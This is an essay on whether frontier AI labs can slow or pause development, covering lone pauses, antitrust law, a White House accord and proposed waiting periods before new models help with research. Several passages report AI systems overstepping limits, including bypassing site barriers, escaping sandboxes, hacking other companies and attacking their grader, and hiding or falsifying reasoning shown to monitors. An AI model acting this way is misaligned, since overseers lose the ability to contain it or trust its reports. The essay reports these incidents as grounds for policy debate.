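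In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around barriers to data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the suspension has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

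The suspension did not take any product off the market or stop any training. It limits what Anthropic can learn about its own models, because testers who keep a model off the live web cannot see how it would behave there. Anthropic may have been right to accept that limit, but competitors had nothing to gain from it.

### The six-week delay

The biggest sacrifice came in November, when Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress. Delaying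 pretraining is a stronger restraint than the delayed release that Johnson (2026) describes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, because Anthropic's own staff cannot use a model that the company has not trained.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, the top of the range for those companies. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

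Investors were untroubled, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, 11 days after a stock market debut that had raised $81 billion. A single day's price can move for many reasons, and a company with that much new money can withstand a delay more easily than most. Anthropic can also use its computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. Any lasting harm to the company depends on whether a competitor gets ahead by January, which nobody knows yet.

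In a passage quoted by Johnson, Amodei disclosed two other restraints. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because the filters that detect misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The passage doesn't include the duration or cost of either restraint. Presumably, the pause reduced sales and the limit on employees' use slowed research.

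Anthropic made its largest known delay nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. Companies can evidently behave better than their rules require. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to predict what Anthropic will do next year, and one voluntary delay is weak evidence of that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains one broader assurance, that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". This assurance is stronger than the published policy because it mentions no competitors, but it also names no test, so outsiders could not tell when it applied. In the same sentence, Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

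### The models that stay inside

Six days before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

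The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But other evidence supports part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company has stronger models than it sells. Johnson writes that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. This makes it plausible that control is a serious problem, though it doesn't establish how many employees think the newest models are unfit for release.

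In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic contradicted the report. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

A company can still use a withheld model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that doubles the speed of its research, then keeps it from the public until July because it is too dangerous. Customers see a six-month pause, but in that time the company's researchers do what would have been a year's work at the old rate, perhaps with extra computing power that would otherwise have served customers. The developer has lost revenue, but it may have gained ground on its rivals. The public is safer from misuse in the meantime, but not from a model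 that sabotages its successors or escapes from the laboratory. Anthropic's policy warns that models used heavily within AI companies could manipulate how later systems are trained and distort the evidence about their safety.

Withholding an AI model also hides a company's progress, because outsiders find it much harder to judge a model they can't use. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can break down if a company's advances stay invisible to its rival for too long. A competitor that hears rumours of a breakthrough may assume the worst and speed up. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping the most capable AI models within the top companies and offering outsiders only products built on them. That would reduce misuse, but it would also leave a few companies in sole possession of the strongest AI, and Leo XIV objects to that concentration of power.

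To slow the internal race, a company has to restrict its own use of its models. Anthropic did this for one model by limiting employees' access, and it plans to try a general rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of that research for about a sixth of the time before the next one arrived. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

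## Can one company usefully pause alone?

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that a single company could stop immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they thought was missing. They also expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

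By November, people who broadly agreed that AI could be catastrophic were arguing over whether that was good enough. They argued mostly on blogs and LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

### Scott Alexander's case for keeping the lead

The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA is his name for the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if the race continues. On this view, a company worried about alignment must stop even if its rivals do not, its employees should resign even if they work on alignment, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on.

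Alexander compares Plan A, a global pause that he hopes would last for decades, with Plan C, which is for a world that fails to get one. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of those that do not, then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They "burn the lead" by using AI on the brink of superintelligence to do alignment research, and release what they hope is an aligned system just before a less careful company would overtake them.

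Alexander prefers Plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in Plan C. That plan needs careful companies with good alignment teams to be in the lead. A careful company that stops gives up its lead, and alignment researchers who resign can no longer help their company use its lead well. He thinks SURA sacrifices Plan C for an infinitesimal or zero increase in the chance of a global pause. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects much of this in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but he calls the likely failure of Plan A Alexander's strongest point.

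Alexander's argument also depends on timing. If alignment research goes much better with very advanced AI, a company that pauses in 2026 uses up its lead when the extra research time is least useful. But very advanced AI is also the most dangerous to work with, and a company that waited would have to recognise the last safe moment to pause while its rivals kept their best models hidden.

A company may also have very little lead to use up in a pause. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. That would leave Plan C with almost no time for research, although a company pausing now would also have less to lose.

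Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he equates Plan C with openly nationalistic racing, because both tell the good side to accelerate so that it has more room to do good later. Any company can believe that it is the good side, and if OpenAI and Anthropic both do, each has a reason to outrun the other. Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he accepted that the careful companies might fail to arrange their pause. This is a large concession, since Plan C depends on close competitors reaching an agreement when racing is most tempting.

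People who do not expect AI to kill everyone can oppose a lone pause too. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years. He argues that companies reduce risk by taking costly precautions, which they can afford only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post; Decker says his views are independent.)

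### Irving's version of a lone pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). Irving says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted this deep in his post. In Irving's version, a frontier developer first announces that it has stopped capability research. The halt could cover only the largest training runs, or also the small experiments that help make later models more capable.

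Pausing training and restricting research slow AI progress by very different amounts. Anthropic's six-week delay in November postponed pretraining while other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly low. By the same modelling, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. So a company that wants to delay dangerous capabilities should restrict research, even though a training pause is easier to announce.

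Irving would let the company write its own definition of the pause. A lone company can name the projects it will stop, whereas a joint pause needs wording that fits companies with different teams and procedures. The company would then invite other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition and make it compatible with their own. The weakness is that the company can exempt its most valuable work.

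The capability researchers would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs, so they would have less reason to join a rival. A company short of computing capacity could also protect its revenue by using chips freed by a pause to serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because of such a shortage. But the extra income from serving more customers might later pay for a bigger training run, in which case the pause would partly finance the work it had postponed.

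Irving's main answer to Alexander is that the company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause, so it risks some of its lead but does not abandon Plan C.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether the company can resume after a failed pause. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a global pause, 30% if the careful company keeps its lead, and 15% if that company leaves the race for good. Suppose also that a global pause will happen only if the company stops first. A permanent stop is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of producing a global pause. If the company instead resumes after a failed attempt, and the lost time has cut the chance of survival from 30% to 28%, stopping is worthwhile with just over a 3% chance of producing a global pause. Alexander could still object that the real chance is even lower, or that a short pause reduces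 the chance of survival by more than two percentage points when leads are so small.

A company's plan to resume also affects whether its rivals have a reason to pause. If the company has stopped for good, a rival gets nothing more from it by pausing too. If the company will restart in three months, a rival that wants both to stop has to pause too to keep it from restarting. But a rival that wants to win can use the three months to get ahead.

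### Is a conditional promise easier to obtain?

Irving says a company willing to stop alone is not necessarily more willing to promise to stop if others do. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and on reasoning from game theory, which he says companies tend not to do.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. To apply its condition, Anthropic's managers would have had to decide whether one company's pause was enough, whether Google's position mattered, and whether a halt to training counted if research continued. By 11 September OpenAI had launched a new model,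 GPT-6 Astra, so even a real halt to training could look like business as usual from outside.

Irving's plan does not fully avoid this problem, because the company must eventually decide whether its rivals have followed. While the evidence is unclear, one company stays paused, whereas under a conditional promise everyone keeps racing. But the paused company is losing money and falling behind, so its managers will be tempted to conclude that nobody has followed.

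A test result can be a better trigger for a pause than a guess about a rival's intentions. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for frontier developers, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, the other developers pause too, and they investigate before resuming. In another version, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. Either way, the companies need to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, and Anthropic's experience with ambiguous biology tests suggests they would find this hard.

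### What could a lone pause change, and what could it cost?

A frontier developer knows things about its own models that outsiders do not. If it gives up income by pausing because of what it has found, its warning is more believable than one made only in an essay. But rivals may still decide that the company has fallen behind, or that its problem is specific to its methods. To change their estimates of the risk, the company would need to publish evidence, for instance that its best model could cause a catastrophe, has harmful aims and evades monitoring. It would also need to explain why other developers should expect the same of their models.

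A pause could also increase pressure from employees and the public. According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult. This followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that AI agents had broken out of their sandboxes. Mowshowitz thinks resigning from a major laboratory and raising the alarm obviously works. The order of events supports him, but the security failures might have alarmed OpenAI's leaders even if nobody had resigned.

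The same publicity might draw cautious researchers from a racing company to the one that had paused, while sending researchers who most want to build powerful systems the other way. Irving's reassignments would help retain only those willing to change their work. The paused company might also lose influence over regulators and customers if its models fell behind, and Plan C depends on its having strong models when the danger is greatest.

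A short pause carries less risk of handing the lead to China. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that American companies could stop for about a month without losing their lead. A commenter, StanislavKrym, corrected the post's account of an earlier forecast but gave dates that support its conclusion. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, had a score on Epoch AI's index that an American model first exceeded on 23 April. A six-month lead would outlast a one-month pause, unless Chinese developers moved faster during the pause. For an American company pausing alone, the more immediate danger is being overtaken by another American company.

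### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei describes a different way for one company to influence the others. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts and publishes safer practices, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity encourages other companies to adopt them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

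Amodei says he is not arguing for rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The first point gives Anthropic a safety argument for staying near the front, whatever it intends.

There is some evidence that safer practices spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But other companies might have taken these steps anyway, and Amodei's story about recruits is a chief executive's account of his own strategy.

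These practices also require much less sacrifice than a pause. A rival can publish a framework or admit an evaluator and keep training, but a rival that copies a pause gives up its chance to catch up with the leader. The record therefore supports Amodei's claim for measures that require little sacrifice, but provides little evidence about whether a company can draw others into one that requires a lot. If his mechanism is as strong as he thinks, though, it also supports Irving's case, because a pause is another responsible practice that recruits could praise to the companies they turn down.

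There is much less evidence about lone pauses. Three months after OpenAI paused, Anthropic delayed pretraining, and Amodei presented the delay as a way to hold Anthropic to a higher standard of safety. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can get. But their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It is too early to say whether anyone will follow Anthropic. Its delay is also a poor test of Irving's plan, because rivals cannot prolong it by joining.

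### When should a lone pause end?

Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions are met. A company pausing alone can settle all three in advance. It could set a first deadline of, say, three months, publish the conditions below and let embedded evaluators judge whether they are met.

| What the evaluators can observe | What the company does |
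|---|---|
| The model or security flaw that prompted the pause still fails its tests | Continues the pause on the affected work, even after the deadline |
| Another frontier developer has stopped comparable work and given evaluators similar access | Extends the pause for a fixed period and negotiates a common definition |
| A rival says it has stopped but gives no access | Continues to the original deadline, but no further on that basis |
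| Governments have set a date for a decision on a wider pause | Extends the pause to that date, once |
| Nobody has followed by the deadline, and the company's own tests are satisfactory | Resumes, with a waiting period before each new model helps with research |

Irving's company resumes if nobody follows, which makes sense when it paused mainly to persuade others. If it paused because it could not control its next model, a rival's decision to keep racing does not make that model any safer. At a UN Security Council briefing, Altman proposed a test that does not depend on what rivals do. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reports that he wants developers to defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control. Alexander's worry applies here in a severe form, because a company that held itself to that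 test could remain stopped while a less careful one built superintelligence.

Some people fear the opposite, that a pause would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. A company pausing alone is even less likely to stop forever by accident, because its investors and competitors would keep reminding it of those benefits. It is more likely to restart too soon, so the evaluators should have to publish their findings before training resumes.

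## Could American AI companies slow down together?

A company that pauses alone risks losing its place to another American company. A joint slowdown would remove that risk. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company all spoke in favour of one, but they have not announced any terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some training separately, each on its own conditions, and American competition law makes it risky for them to agree to do more.

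### A breakout and an employee letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

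A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A letter to their own employers could have led only to another company pausing alone.

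### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said Anthropic had seen similar but less severe incidents.

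Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because developers could have done little with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

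Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer first admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that with coordinated pacing, the companies would lose no commercial advantage and the United States would lose none of its lead. The claim about companies is plausible if everyone slows equally, but the claim about the American lead is harder to accept because the best Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind. American companies cannot slow down for a year or two and keep a lead of that size unless something slows Chinese developers too.

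Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and he said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with the plan (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

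The companies have acted differently since then. Anthropic brought in evaluators from METR in October and delayed its next model in November. OpenAI had paused training over the summer. In September, Lotz reports, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It is unclear whether this was a new pause or a continuation of the earlier one. OpenAI also launched a range of products that month meant to make AI more independent. Lotz mentions no delay at Google or at Musk's company.

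### Why an agreement might be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

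The companies might still lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said competition in their industry was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on people outside the market. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the proven harm.

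The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal danger. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Felstead adds that a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating to work, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed.

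The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in a California federal court on behalf of paying users nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs consider the executives' replies of 12 September an illegal agreement to give customers less for their money. They trace the agreement to the employee letter, which had mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

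The plaintiffs' case looks weak on these facts. An executive who praises an essay has not agreed to limit what the company builds. The letter is even weaker evidence because it asked the government to act, and American antitrust law has generally let competitors lobby together since the Supreme Court's *Noerr* decision in 1961. But if public approval of an essay is enough to prompt a class action, a signed agreement with dates and penalties would almost certainly prompt one too.

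### Exemption or guidance?

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means that it saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and said that Trump would set the policy, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

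Some critics of the technology companies agree with the administration here. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, though they do want properly structured safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and hardly any of them wanted Congress to write an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help, perhaps through a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing routes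 in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

Shared tests and security standards probably fit within that leeway more easily than a limit on speed does. Guidance would also protect the companies only from the agency that gave it. State attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, as Felstead notes, and a letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another.

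### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September the president brought technology executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

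None of the controls that Basu and Mascellino list would limit a company's speed. A signatory could admit evaluators, brief its board, pass its audits and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The accord may still help a later slowdown, because a company that has accepted outside evaluators in principle will find it awkward to refuse them when they are needed to check a limit. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done.

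### What a law adds to a promise

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally when keeping it began to seem too great a sacrifice. A company can lobby to weaken a statute, but it cannot withdraw one on its own. A statute also applies to companies that never wanted to slow down, so a cautious developer does not have to guess what the others will do.

A penalty for racing can make pausing the better choice even for a developer that cares only about winning. In the low-risk version of the game between Alder and Birch, a developer whose rival paused could expect 80 from racing and 50 from pausing. If the rival raced, it could expect 35 from racing and 8 from pausing. A penalty of more than 30, if it were certain to be imposed, would make pausing better in both cases. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 60. An ordinary fine might be far too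 small to deter companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which is one reason to also give a regulator the power to stop a training run.

### From the leaked bill to the November principles

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it conceded was "not precise enough".

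Six weeks later, in the second part of his essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the rules. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before its release. Outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would watch the companies. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement. A qualified agency would block models that crossed capability thresholds without safety and security measures to match.

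| | Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators, who need no licence | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
| How the government blocks a model | It must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | It follows a defined administrative process, and can block training as well as release |
| What happens to state laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

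The November version is stricter on all three points. Parekh thinks the testing and threshold rules together nearly amount to requiring a licence to train a model, because an agency could stop a model without showing that disaster was imminent. But the principles are part of an essay, not a bill like the draft, so Anthropic will show how committed it is to them when it has to support or oppose specific wording in Congress.

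OpenAI's essay of the same day does not go as far. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved that their safeguards worked. Parekh observes that they gave the government no role and named no waiting period or means of enforcement. If the companies agreed among themselves to set and keep such limits, they would face the antitrust problem.

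### How the speed limit would work

Amodei's proposed law would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own version is a 14-day wait, during which the new model may do safety and security research.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival that the law does not cover. If the company makes no progress during a 90-day wait and the rival continues at the same speed, the lead shrinks to about three months. This is the worst case. In practice, the company would continue its research with the old model. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of T days delays later progress by T(1 − 1/k) days.

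| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 18 days | 3 days |
| 2 times | 45 days | 7 days |
| 10 times | 81 days | 13 days |

Requiring a wait before a new model can help build the next is attractive because it slows researchers only slightly while AI gives them modest help, and slows them most when a new model would transform their work, which is when they most need time to examine it. The wait also limits the speed of an intelligence explosion. If it lasts 90 days, at most about four successive models a year can each help build the next, compared with 26 if it lasts 14 days.

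The rule doesn't change which of the companies it covers is ahead. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 January and a competitor finishes an equally good one on 1 March. After waiting 90 days, the first can use its model for research from 1 April and the second from 30 May, so the gap is still about two months.

This works only if the law compares each model with its own maker's previous one. Anthropic's rule covers a model that "advances the frontier". If a statute applied that test to the whole industry, the second company's model would only match the first company's and might not be covered. The second company could then start using its model on 1 March, a month before the leader could use its own, which would put the company that finished first at a disadvantage.

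Companies could also look for ways around the rule. One might train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, so that none counted as "significantly" more capable. Another might call its work safety research even though it also made the next model more capable. Evaluators with access to companies' experiments could catch some of this, but only if the law defined a capability gain clearly enough for them to recognise one.

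The gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 illustrates why Amodei wants a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors who want new models. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. According to Parekh, he describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could presumably end them too. While Anthropic is the only company that waits, every extra day puts it further behind OpenAI and Google.

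### Who would gain from the rules?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping new competitors out. The criticism has some merit, since a speed limit that preserves the gaps between companies keeps the leader ahead. A company new to the frontier would also face its first audits and waiting periods while trying to overtake rivals that were used to them. The leaked draft gave critics more reason for suspicion because it would have overridden some state laws.

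Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Small companies would be exempt because the rules start near the frontier. An agency could stop Anthropic's own training runs, a power that a company wanting only protection would have little reason to seek. Amodei also says that obeying the rules should not shield AI companies from liability, although such a shield is among the most valuable favours a regulator can give an industry. Whether the law favoured incumbents would depend mostly on details such as who sat on the agency and how a newcomer could qualify.

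In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and thought the right response to Amodei's essay was to stop entrusting him with so much power.

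Karpf's objection is strongest against the second step of the September plan, in which companies would coordinate and the government would mainly give permission. Leo XIV makes a similar point when he denies that technical power confers a right to govern. The November principles partly answer this objection, since Congress would write the limits and a public agency would enforce them. Amodei's motives would matter less under such a law than under a private agreement, because the law would bind Anthropic even if he had proposed it for selfish reasons. But the agency would need expertise, and at first most of the people who understand frontier models would be current or former employees of the companies it regulated.

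### Investors and contracts

A common rule would protect a cautious company from losing investors to a faster rival. But Anthropic would still have to make the payments on its $895 billion of commitments if every American company slowed down together. The industry would therefore have a shared interest in weakening the rule, which is a worse political problem than one company's temptation to cheat.

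In September Amodei considered both limiting the computing power companies use for research into new capabilities and setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds, because a company can get past one by making its model safer. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds would not. A company whose new model failed the test could still earn money by running its older models for customers.

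Executives appear to see a conflict between public investors and caution. Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Later that month he said that OpenAI would delay its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will want a return too. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. It also included a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which may help Anthropic if shareholders later sue over a delay.

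### Trump's objection about China

President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology. A law that slowed only American companies would seem to give up part of the country's lead.

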